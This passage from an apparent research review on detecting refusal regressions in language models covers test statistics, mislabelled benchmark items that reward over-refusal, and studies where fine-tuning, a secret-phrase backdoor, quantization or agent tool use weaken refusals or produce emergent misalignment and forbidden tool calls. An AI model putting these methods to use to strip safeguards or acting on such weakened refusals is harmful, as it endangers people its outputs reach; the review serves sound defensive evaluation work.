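V is the variation between items in the model's chance of passing, W is the average run-to-run variation on a single item, K is the number of runs per item and n is the number of items. Reruns reduce only W's contribution to the variance. In Miller's example, where the chance of passing is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items, reruns can remove at most two-thirds of the variance.

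How much it helps to rerun a sentinel item depends on how the behaviour has broken. Suppose a model now always complies with a quarter of the requests in a category and always refuses the rest. Running one item ten times has the same 25% chance of finding the problem as running it once, whereas running ten different items once each has a 94% chance. If the model instead has a one-in-four chance of complying each time it receives any request in the category, ten runs of one item also have a 94% chance. Testers don't know in advance which kind of break they will face, and different items work for both.

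Reruns are more useful after a failure, because they show whether the model fails the item consistently or only occasionally. Miller advises against reducing the variation in a model's responses by lowering its temperature setting. At zero temperature, the model always picks the most likely next word, so a model that normally begins its reply with a refusal nine times in ten could pass every run.

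Rewording a request gives the tester a new prompt, but the model may respond to all the versions in the same way. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ (rho), which is 0 when responses to related items are no more alike than any others, and 1 when they are always the same. If a set has n items in groups of m, its effective size is roughly:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this formula on school mathematics problems generated from templates. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the score varied between samples with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. When they came from ten templates with ten variants each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. The correlation between variants of the same template was about 0.74, which makes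 the 100 problems as informative as about 13 independent ones.

A sentinel set of 20 requests, each in ten wordings, would have an effective size of about 26 at that correlation. If a model passed all 200 prompts, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 11%, rather than the 1.5% that 200 independent prompts would give. But ρ varies greatly with the kind of grouping. For coding tasks grouped by software project, Qiu estimated it at 0.037, which would give the same set an effective size of 150 and a bound of 2%. The correlation for refusals of reworded requests might be closer to either figure. Kaplan cautiously treats six rewordings of a question as one unit when calculating the margin of error.

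A perfect record gives no estimate of the correlation ρ or of an item's difficulty. Qiu estimates ρ from earlier results on similar problems. For ceiling items, the results would have to come from models that fail some of those items. Even then, the estimate might not apply to the next regression, since ρ on the coding tasks ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across most of the systems tested.

Error bars in many evaluations may be too narrow. Kaplan cites a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

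### Adding up evidence across releases

A small regression may never cause four failures in one run but still produce more failures than normal in release after release. A cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial inspection, adds up such small excesses. After each release, the tester updates a running total:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + failures − 1)

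The 1 is an allowance for normal failures. It lies between the 0.6 failures that a healthy model averages on 200 items and the 2 that a model with a 1% failure rate would average. The total usually stays near zero for a healthy model and tends to climb if the failure rate rises. The tester raises an alarm when the total reaches 5.

For example, suppose five successive releases fail 2, 1, 3, 2 and 2 items. The total after each release is 1, 1, 3, 4 and 5, so the fifth release triggers the alarm, although no release failed as many as four items.

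If the model has not regressed, this chart gives a false alarm about once in 630 releases, roughly half as often as the four-failure rule. If the failure rate rises to 1% and stays there, the chart takes 5.5 releases on average to detect it, compared with 7 for the four-failure rule. The chart is slower than the four-failure rule to detect larger regressions. At a 2% failure rate, it has a 21% chance of raising an alarm on the first release, compared with 57% for the four-failure rule. A tester can run both rules on the same results, but this gives slightly more false alarms.

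For a developer that releases a few models a year, 5.5 releases is too long to wait. The chart suits teams that test internal versions every day or every week. It also needs the same items and grader throughout, since a change in either could shift the total even if the model had not changed.

### Why healthy models fail ceiling items

All these alarm rules depend on the assumed normal failure rate of 0.3%. If healthy models actually fail 1% of the time, the four-failure rule raises a false alarm on 14% of releases. A healthy model can fail an item because the label is wrong, the grader misjudges the response, or the model makes a real mistake.

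Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, separated label errors from model errors in samples from 15 older benchmarks on which leading models already scored highly. They gave each question to several models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers in the benchmarks and removed questions that were ambiguous or contradictory. In a sample of 300 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, they removed 26 questions and corrected one. The average number of errors per model then fell from 10.1 to 5.2, so about half the apparent failures were due to faults in the benchmark. Across the 14 text benchmarks, that share ranged from 0% to 93%.

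Real failures remained after the cleaning. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up the result of a division when it was already a whole number. It did so 20% of the time on specially constructed problems whose answer was a prime number. Researchers had commonly blamed bad labels for the last few per cent of errors on such benchmarks, which makes a narrow fault like this easy to miss. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may not share their faults, but the method would still apply.

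Vendrow and colleagues inspected only questions that at least one model missed, so their method would not catch a mislabeled question if every model's answer matched the wrong label.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong labels in a larger collection of 20,986 items, using responses from 114 models. They extended the two-parameter model with a floor, c, and a ceiling, d, on the chance of a pass:

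P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The statistical model uses d to represent a normal failure rate. If d is 0.997, even the most able model fails the item 0.3% of the time. To find wrong labels, Land and Bikel fitted each item once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and compared how well each version fit the responses. If the version with d = 0 fits better, more able models are less likely to give the labelled answer, which suggests that the label is wrong. Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong labels, excluding items where either answer was defensible. A language model made most of those judgements, so the figure is approximate.

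This method can't check unanimous items either. Before fitting, Land and Bikel removed 1,685 items on which every model except the specialised reward models gave the same answer. That answer matched the label on all but 27 of them. More than half of the 1,685 came from safety tests. The filters removed about a third of the items in the safety part of RewardBench, a benchmark that asks models to choose the better of two responses.

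The audit found that some of the safety labels it could check were plainly wrong. In RewardBench's safety section, every mislabelled item it found marked an over-refusal as the better response. In one, a user asked for help drafting a legal notice about a shared fence, and the response labelled as better was the one that declined. RM-Bench, a similar benchmark, includes the question "How do I beat my wife in checkers?" In several versions of that item, both responses treated the question as a request for help with violence, and the models had no clear favourite. Both benchmarks test how models judge responses rather than whether they refuse, so these errors can't be used to estimate how many refusal items are mislabelled.

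A ceiling item with a wrong label can cause a false alarm. If every current model refuses a harmless request and the label marks refusal as correct, they all pass the item. A later model that understands the request and helps would then fail, although it had improved. A person should therefore check the label of each ceiling item before adding it to a regression suite, because the label can be wrong even when every model passes.

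Grader errors could easily exceed the assumed normal failure rate. Kaplan used a language model to decide whether replies to harmful requests were refusals, and the model agreed with reviewers on 71 of 72 replies. If a grader wrongly failed one refusal in 72, a 200-item set would average about three false failures per run, and the four-failure rule would raise a false alarm about 30% of the time. But one disagreement in 72 is compatible with an error rate from about 0.04% to 7.5%, so a tester would need a much larger check to know a particular grader's error rate. Graders can also pass harmful responses, which lowers the detection rate.

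Testers can measure the normal failure rate by running an unchanged model repeatedly. Kaplan did this by running each of 40 combinations of model and settings twice. On the harmful requests, none of the 40 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, as a sound test should find when nothing has changed. Comparing a new release with the previous one on the same items also helps, because a mislabeled item will usually fail both times and so won't look like a change.

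With so few failures per run, a person can read them all. Suppose that reading removes the failures caused by label or grader errors, lowering the normal failure rate from 0.3% to 0.1%. The tester could then set the alarm at three failures instead of four. The chance of a false alarm would fall to about 0.1%, and the chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate to 2% would increase from 57% to 76%, provided the readers didn't dismiss real failures.

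## Experiments in which further training or compression weakens refusal

How many sentinel items testers need depends on how much a real regression raises the failure rate. Researchers have measured this increase by comparing a model's responses to harmful requests before and after fine-tuning or compression. The results for plain requests matter most here, because a damaged model that obeys disguised requests (jailbreaks) but still refuses plain ones will pass every sentinel item.

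### Fine-tuning on harmful and harmless data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, ran the experiments that most later studies build on. They collected 330 plain harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited. GPT-4 graded each response from 1 to 5 (most harmful), and only a 5 counted towards the failure rate. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune on its servers, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had published. Both models are now several generations old.

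Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7b-Chat failed one of the 330 requests. Its average grade was 1.06, so nearly all its other responses got a 1, and almost every request was a ceiling item for that model. After fine-tuning on ten harmful requests with harmful answers, none of them from the test, it failed 50.0% of the requests. The same fine-tuning raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's failure rate from 1.8% to 88.8%.

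Harmless training data weakened refusal less, but still substantially. Qi and colleagues used Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. After one pass through Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama-2-7b-Chat's from 0.3% to 16.1%. After Dolly, their failure rates were 23.9% and 12.1%. A customer who only wanted a more useful assistant could have weakened its refusals this way without knowing.

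These figures can be turned into an estimate for sentinel items. If a model fails a share f₀ of the requests before a change and f₁ after it, then among the requests it used to pass, the share that now fail is at least:

(f₁ − f₀) / (1 − f₀)

For the models trained on Alpaca, this gives a failure rate of at least 28% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and at least 16% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Suppose a tester has 50 requests that the original model passed and raises an alarm if the new model fails two or more. If a healthy model fails each request 0.3% of the time, as in the previous section, the false-alarm rate is about 1%. The tester would detect the change in either model more than 99% of the time.

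Training on harmless data weakened refusal unevenly across the 11 categories. Refusal of requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning was among the worst affected in both models and with every harmless dataset. Qi and colleagues suggest that the developers' safety training may have covered these categories less thoroughly. A sentinel set made up only of the most shocking requests might therefore understate the damage.

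Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples that encouraged obedience but contained nothing harmful, and its failure rate rose from 0% to 87.3%. However, every test request came with the same role-playing instructions as the training examples, so the result doesn't show whether the model would also have obeyed requests without those instructions.

They also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply only when a request contained a secret phrase. It failed on 63.3% of requests with the phrase but only 4.2% without it, compared with 1.8% for the original model. A set of 50 plain requests would detect the rise from 1.8% to 4.2% only about a third of the time.

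### Replications on newer models

Training on openly harmful examples still removes refusals. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) fine-tuned five models on 300 harmful requests with harmful answers, and the share of harmful test prompts that succeeded rose from near zero to over 96% in all five. The test prompts seem to come from the same collection as the training examples, so the models may have memorised some of them. Even so, a change this large would show up in a handful of sentinel items.

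The evidence that training on harmless data weakens refusal is more mixed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and Dolly, with five random seeds for each combination. They tested the models on the 440 plain requests in SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 categories of risk. Compliance rose substantially for both models with both datasets. Results varied most for Llama trained on Dolly, which complied with 73% to 82% of the requests depending only on the seed.

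A nine-point spread makes it hard to compare two fine-tuning methods, but it matters little to a tester who only needs to know whether refusal has broken down. Fraser and colleagues also ran the benchmark five times on the same model and found that scores generally varied more after fine-tuning. The damaged models apparently responded inconsistently to more of the requests, so some items could pass on one run and fail on the next.

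*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) likewise found that harmful requests succeeded more often after Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B had trained on mathematics, sentiment classification or code. But *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), a larger study by the same Canadian group as Fraser's, found much smaller effects. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues trained four Llama and Qwen models until they did well on a particular task, then gave them 1,840 unsafe prompts. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to 5.1% of the prompts before training and between 3.6% and 7.8% afterwards, depending on the task. Qwen-3-4B started at 27.0% and became safer after training on three of the four tasks. In general, harmful responses became more common early in training and then declined, so a test of the finished model could miss a temporary increase.

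One apparent exception was mostly a grading error. Training on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, raised the measured harmful response rate of Qwen-3-8B from 6.8% to 35.8% and that of Qwen-3-4B from 27.0% to 48.7%. The training answers were single letters, and the models began answering harmful requests with single letters too. Llama Guard, the classifier used for grading, labelled many of these replies unsafe. A sentinel set with the same grader would report a regression because of these misgraded replies, though anyone who read the transcripts would see that the model had stopped answering properly.

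Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B before and after training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The trained model gave harmful responses more often than the original to 500 prompts that GPT-4o had classified as clearly harmful in intent. On SORRY-Bench, which also has milder requests such as those for unqualified medical or legal advice, it gave harmful responses much less often than the original. This contrast is the most relevant result for sentinel items, because an average over all the prompts would partly hide the increase in harmful responses to the clearly harmful ones. GPT-4o's labels matched a human check on only 78 of 100 prompts.

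Results differ between studies even when the model and training data are the same. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on GSM8K, *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety, though a smaller one than from harmful data, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the overall rate rose only from 5.1% to 6.9%. Differences in prompts, training settings and graders could explain the gap. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on Alpaca, their two graders often gave opposite directions of change. As training went on, Llama Guard classified fewer responses as harmful, while the SORRY-Bench grader classified more as compliant.

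Developers can try to protect refusals during fine-tuning, but the result still needs testing. Qi and colleagues mixed 100 examples of refusals into a training set of 100 harmful examples, which reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's failure rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tried SafeLoRA, a method that adjusts the trained weights to preserve safe behaviour. It made both Llama models safer in most cases, though they usually lost some accuracy, but it made Qwen-3-8B less safe after training on science questions.

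### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also worsen a model's behaviour in areas that have little to do with refusal. Betley, Tan and colleagues named this effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Fraser and colleagues report that the model in that experiment was trained to write insecure code and then behaved badly in response to a range of unrelated questions. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found the same effect in all four of its models after training on each of three narrow datasets, covering bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. Models that had behaved much better before this training were no more resistant.

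Refusal items might not detect when further training makes a model broadly misaligned. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared ordinary GPT-4o with a version that OpenAI had trained to answer every query. The second version would fail almost any refusal item, yet before further training it gave misaligned answers only 7% of the time, in a few narrow areas such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. After training on incorrect answers, both versions became broadly misaligned to a similar degree.

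So a model can lack refusals without being broadly misaligned, and training it to refuse doesn't protect it from becoming misaligned. The comparison doesn't show how often misaligned models still refuse plainly harmful requests. If they often do, a test set made only of refusal items would give false reassurance.

A ceiling item can also be an ordinary question rather than a harmful request, such as a question about money or relationships to which every current model gives a harmless answer. Questions like these could detect emergent misalignment directly. Kaplan's result on turning down extra resources and powers, described in the previous section, also suggests this.

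### Compressed models

Quantization changes a model without teaching it anything new, commonly by reducing each weight from 16 bits to 4 or 8. People who compress a model this way may check that the smaller version is still capable and assume that it still refuses what the original refused.

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, compared full-precision and quantized models on 1,067 open-ended safety questions, chosen because GPT-4o classified them as likely to be refused. Human reviewers rated 7.36% of responses from the full-precision Llama-3.1-8B as unsafe, compared with 7.77% from a 4-bit version made with the QUIK method, a difference of about four responses. For a 2-bit version made with QUIP#, they rated 13.45% as unsafe, and another 6.28% were gibberish or repetition.

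The best compression method for one model could be the worst for another. When a language model judged the responses, QUIK left Llama-3.1-8B as safe as before but reduced Mistral-7B's share of safe responses from 84.8% to 76.4%. Another method, AWQ, reduced Llama's share by 3.6 percentage points and Mistral's by 1.7. A tester therefore can't approve a compressed model just because the same method worked well on another model.

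*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) found larger losses. It examined 51 combinations of model and storage format, with models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine of them, the refusal rate on the plain harmful requests in AdvBench fell by 12 to 68 percentage points, while the quality of the model's writing stayed about the same or improved. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods that together accounted for 11 of the 51 combinations. The largest fall was in a GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B, whose main quality score rose by 8.5 points.

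This is strong evidence for running at least a few plain requests on every derivative model. Someone who checked only the quality of those nine versions would probably have approved them, but a short sentinel set would have exposed the problem. The study is limited by having a single author, relying on language models as judges and covering only small models. However, when a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 of the responses, the conclusions about the affected versions didn't change.

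Some 4-bit versions showed little change in refusal. In GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, refusal changed by at most 2.7 points for versions with the 4-bit Q4_K_M setting or a more precise one, according to the main judge.

Kadadekar also tested whether the wording of refusals could serve as a warning. As refusal weakened, the models tended to drop their standard opening phrases and give longer, more varied replies. A score based on these changes flagged all nine affected versions and a borderline tenth, and classed 23 of 45 compressed versions as low risk. Kadadekar set the score's weights and cut-off using the same collection of models, so it would need recalibrating for other models.

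Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, shows more clearly what plain requests can miss. Kaya tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters in two ways. In one test, the model received a plain harmful request along with the first eight tokens (words or parts of words) of a compliant reply, which it then continued. In the other, it received a jailbreak prompt and wrote the whole reply itself.

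When Kaya supplied the opening of a reply, the 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content in 24.2% of cases, compared with 18.0% for the original, according to a language-model judge. In a sample that Kaya labelled, the increase was 19 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 6 to 33. Without the opening, the original almost never complied and the increase was smaller, so plain requests were a less sensitive test of this model.

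Llama-3.2-3B changed in the opposite direction. Its 4-bit version complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%, and with fewer of SORRY-Bench's requests. But it also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Its refusals of plain harmless requests hardly changed, so an over-refusal test using only those would have missed the problem too. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

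Kaya also tested random errors as large as the rounding errors, and these had little effect on average. Reversing the real errors tended to reverse the change in behaviour, and doubling them made it larger. So the change depended on the particular rounding errors in each version, and no measurement in the study predicted which versions would change. Kaya advises testing each compressed version against its original. After a developer publishes a model's weights, many compressed versions may appear, and few of the people who make them will run a long safety test, so a short one is appealing.

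No 8-bit version changed significantly after correction for multiple tests. But when Kaya supplied the opening, the 8-bit versions got a different label on 3% to 10% of individual requests, with changes in both directions that roughly cancelled out. Labels on borderline requests change easily, so one new failure among them is weak evidence of a regression, and weaker than a new failure on a request the model had always refused firmly.

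None of these three studies covered merged models, which combine the weights of several others, or distilled models, which are trained to imitate another model's outputs. Their results may not apply to either kind.

### Why refusal is easily disturbed

One explanation is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Kaya cites 2025 work by Qi and colleagues that found refusal concentrated there. A model that opens with a refusal usually continues to refuse, but if it begins without refusing, little stops it from complying. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers may teach a model to begin every reply helpfully, including replies to harmful requests. Results from the original Qwen2.5-3B fit this account. It almost never complied unaided, but did so 18% of the time when Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of the reply.

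Another explanation is that a small change to the weights could weaken many kinds of refusal at once if a single direction in the model's activations controls them. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Kaya cites Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found that refusal depends largely on one such direction, and that a model is more likely to refuse the further its activations lie along it.

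Results from compressed models suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Kadadekar found that the refusal direction was almost unchanged in every compressed version tested, even where refusal had collapsed. Its cosine similarity to the original stayed above 0.97, where 1 would mean an identical direction. In Kaya's tests, the rounding errors moved both models along the refusal direction as expected from their behaviour, but some other versions moved nearly as far without changing behaviour.

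Researchers have also studied why training on harmless data affects refusals. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) finds that the weight changes that improve performance on a task often conflict with those that preserve safety. Fraser and colleagues replaced the answers in Alpaca and Dolly with Llama-3.2-1B's own answers to the same questions, then trained the model on those. The loss of safety was much smaller than with the original answers, which suggests that the content of the training data matters more than the process of training. Removing harmful examples from the training data isn't enough to prevent this loss, because harmless examples can also cause it and, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out, they pass filters that look for harmful text.

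### How well the results apply to ceiling items

The experiments mostly used general safety benchmarks, which include many requests that are not ceiling items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that their large group of models differed on 438 SORRY-Bench requests, nearly all of the 440 that Fraser and colleagues used. Refusals may be harder to break on requests that every model refuses. Kaya cites a 2026 study by Razan and Shivam in which 4-bit compression broke the refusals that were weakest in the original model. If that is generally true, mild damage will show up first on harder requests, and ceiling items will fail only when the damage is severe.

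Qi and colleagues' results show that even reliable refusals can fail after further training. Llama-2-7b-Chat failed one of 330 requests before it was trained on Alpaca and about 53 afterwards, so at least 52 of the failures were on requests it had previously passed. But the model is old, and the requests were ceiling items only for that model, not for a wide group of models.

Severe, widespread damage is also the easiest kind to find by other means, since almost any safety test will reveal that a model has started to comply with half of all harmful requests. In these cases, ceiling items need fewer responses to detect the damage. If a change adds six percentage points to the failure rate, a 50-item set with a normal failure rate of 0.3% would detect it about 80% of the time. If the model already failed 27% of the requests, as Qwen-3-4B did, a set of the same size with a similar false-alarm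 rate would detect the change only about 10% of the time. This comparison assumes that the damage affects both kinds of request equally, which Razan and Shivam's result makes doubtful.

The table estimates how often a 50-item set with an alarm at two failures would have detected each change. The estimates use the minimum failure rate from the formula above. They assume that the sentinel items are as likely to fail after the change as the other requests the original model passed, and would be too high if the sentinel items are less likely to fail. Kadadekar reports changes in refusal, so those rows show the increase in failures in percentage points.

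| Study | Intervention | Model | Failures before | Failures after | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Ten harmful examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | Over 99% |
| Qi and colleagues | Ten harmful examples | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | Over 99% |
| Qi and colleagues | Harmless data (Alpaca) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 31.8% | Over 99% |
| Qi and colleagues | Harmless data (Alpaca) | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 16.1% | Over 99% |
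| Qi and colleagues | Hidden trigger, tested without it | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 4.2% | 35% |
| *Learning to Stay Safe* | 300 harmful examples | Five models | Near 0% | Over 96% | Over 99% |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | School mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 25% |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Science questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 3.6% | No overall loss |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Multiple-choice science | Qwen-3-8B | 6.8% | 35.8% | Over 99%, largely from incoherent replies |
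| Kharinaev and colleagues | 4-bit QUIK | Llama-3.1-8B | 7.4% | 7.8% | 2% |
| Kharinaev and colleagues | 2-bit QUIP# | Llama-3.1-8B | 7.4% | 13.5% | 85% |
| Kadadekar | 4-bit GPTQ | Llama-3.2-1B | – | Up 68 points | Over 99% |
| Kadadekar | 4-bit GPTQ | Mistral-7B | – | Up 12 points | 99% |
| Kaya | Default 4-bit version | Qwen2.5-3B | Near 0% | Smaller rise than with a supplied opening | Unclear |

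## Experiments in which models refuse in chat but comply as agents

A model may refuse a request in chat but carry it out as an agent, with no change to its weights. Several experiments measure how often this happens.

### What tools change

A chat model answers a request for a forged passport with one reply. An agent repeatedly calls a tool, such as a web search, reads the result and chooses the next call, until it finishes the task or gives up. It therefore pursues a harmful goal over several steps, many of which, such as searching the web or sending an email, would be harmless in another task.

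The harness's instructions can also push the model to act. The default system prompt in the AgentHarm benchmark tells the model to call all the tools it needs and not to ask the user follow-up questions.

A grader that reads only the model's final message can pass a harmful run, because the harm comes from the model's actions. An email ordering a forged passport, for example, causes harm whatever the model tells the user afterwards.

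### AgentHarm

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 plainly malicious tasks for agents, ten in each of 11 categories such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Each task needs two to eight different tools, all of them simulated. The email tool, for example, returns a confirmation but sends nothing. Every task comes in four versions, with more or less detail and with or without a hint about which tool to call first. Each task also has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. For example, one harmful task is to find a forger on the dark web and order a fake passport, and its counterpart is to report a lost passport to a consulate.

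Each task has its own checklist, and ordinary code does most of the checking. For the passport task, the code checks whether the agent called the right tools in the right order and wrote to the right address. A language model judges only narrow questions, such as whether the email really asks for a passport. The harm score is the average share of the checklist that the agent completes. A separate language-model judge decides whether the agent refused.

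Many models from 2024 carried out these tasks without any jailbreak. Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of them and had a harm score of 82.2%. GPT-4o refused 48.9% and scored 48.4%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% and scored 13.5%. These scores don't show how current models behave.

The results show that harm scores depend on a model's skill as well as on how often it refuses. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Sonnet refused almost the same share of tasks (75.5% and 76.1%), but their harm scores were 7.4% and 20.7% because Claude was better at finishing the tasks it accepted. A tester who tracked harm scores could therefore mistake a gain in skill for a safety regression, or miss a real drop in refusals in a less capable model.

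Changing only the harness could also weaken refusal. Some providers let developers force the model to call a tool. With that setting on, Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rate on the same requests fell from 83.7% to 63.3%.

### Matched requests in chat and with tools

Andriushchenko and colleagues also rewrote some of their tasks as chat requests that needed no tools. All four models they tested, GPT-4o and three Claude models, refused more often in chat. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of the chat requests and 50.0% of the agent tasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 95.5% and 88.6%. So at least 31% of the requests that GPT-4o refused in chat were not refused as agent tasks. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figure is at least 7%. The sample was probably small, because the published percentages fit a set of 44 requests. If the set was that size, each Claude model refused only three more requests in chat than as agent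 tasks.

In October 2026, Gupta, Saha and colleagues published a larger comparison, *Behavior Beyond Text*, for which they wrote 384 matched sets of harmful prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. The prompts in each set had the same aim but were given to the model in plain chat, with tools, and with tools plus jailbreak-style pressure. The tools could place trades, retrieve patient records or change a student's grade. Fixed rules flagged a tool call as unsafe if, for example, it requested protected data or gave a false authorisation.

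The table shows the results with tools but no added pressure. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal | Unsafe call without a chat refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

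For Llama and Gemma, a refusal in chat roughly halved the chance of an unsafe tool call on the matching agent request, but for Qwen it made little difference. Command R's low rates are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because it called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests and all of those calls were unsafe.

None of these models came close to refusing every request in chat, so for each model, most of the requests were not ones it always refused. If weak refusals break first, as some of the compression results suggest, models may be more likely to keep refusing as agents when they always refuse a request in chat. The agent prompts also named particular tools to use, so they differed from the chat prompts in more than whether tools were available.

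Gupta and colleagues tested whether the refusal direction described in the previous section could explain why models make unsafe tool calls. In four of the five models, activations had a smaller component along this direction when tools were available, and in all five, lower values were associated with unsafe calls. Restoring the value from the chat version eliminated between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model stopped calling tools altogether. A weaker refusal signal therefore explains part of the gap between chat and agent behavior, and much less of it in some models than in others.

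A model can also refuse and comply in the same run. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six commercial and open-weight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All six sometimes ended with a refusal after already making a forbidden tool call. This still happened 219 times when the system prompt told the model to check that each action was authorised.

Some of those runs may be less serious than they sound, because in four of the six subject areas any call to a tool that reads sensitive data counted as forbidden. A model that looked at the records and then declined to pass them on would fail. Five of the seven harmful scenarios in each area used a jailbreak technique, so the count doesn't show how often requests without one succeed. Changing the wording of the system prompt moved the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 percentage points in the least affected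 model and 57 in the most affected.

### Fine-tuning a model to be an agent

Developers often train a model on records of completed tasks to make it a better agent. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, did this using only harmless web-browsing and coding tasks, then gave the models harmful ones.

| Model and type of task | Refused before | Refused after | Harmful tasks done before | Harmful tasks done after |
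|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 31.8% | 7.9% | 23.8% | 61.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 3.2% | 4.8% | 27.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3.2% | 12.7% | 14.3% | 57.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 15.2% | 2.6% | 43.4% | 66.1% |
| GLM-4-9B, code | 13.7% | 1.5% | 63.3% | 72.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 6.0% | 3.1% | 58.3% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, code | 40.1% | 37.0% | 30.1% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 19.9% | 3.2% | 50.2% | 77.8% |

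After the training, the models completed more harmful tasks in all eight cases, but refusals fell in only six. Qwen refused more web tasks than before and still completed four times as many, presumably because it had become more competent, so part of what the title calls "misalignment" is a gain in skill. Refusals fell most clearly in Llama on web tasks and Gemini on code.

Most of these models already refused rarely, so the experiment had no ceiling items on which a regression could appear. The figures cover only agent tasks, so they don't show whether the models' refusals in chat also weakened. If chat refusals held up, all eight fine-tuned models would have passed a chat sentinel set.

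Every refusal by the original Llama on the web tasks began with "I cannot". After the training, the model became much more likely to open its replies by starting the task, which fits the earlier finding that refusal depends on the first few words of a reply. When Hahm and colleagues forced the trained model's replies to begin with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task, but its success rate on harmless ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%.

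### Anthropic's tests of malicious agent use

Anthropic tests its models as coding agents in Claude Code, its programming tool, with requests that break its usage policy, such as writing malware or building software to monitor someone without consent. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran each malicious request ten times, and the model refused in 83.20% of the 490 tests. Anthropic then repeated the tests after adding a system prompt with extra instructions and a reminder, whenever the model read a file, to consider whether the file was malicious. The refusal rate rose to 99.59%.

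With the additions, the failure rate fell from 16.8% to 0.4%, although the weights and requests were the same. The requests were then almost ceiling items for this model, but many would have been useless as sentinels without the additions. An agent test item is therefore at ceiling only in a particular harness, so a tester has to record the harness along with the item.

By July 2026, when Anthropic reported on Claude Opus 5, the coding test had 61 malicious requests and used the Claude Code system prompt by default. A second test, for models operating a computer, had 112 harmful tasks covering surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse.

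| Model | Malicious coding requests refused | Success on permitted coding requests | Harmful computer tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.42% | 99.82% | 81.70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.37% | 91.55% | 84.68% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.25% | 99.64% | 85.71% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.00% | 99.82% | 93.75% |

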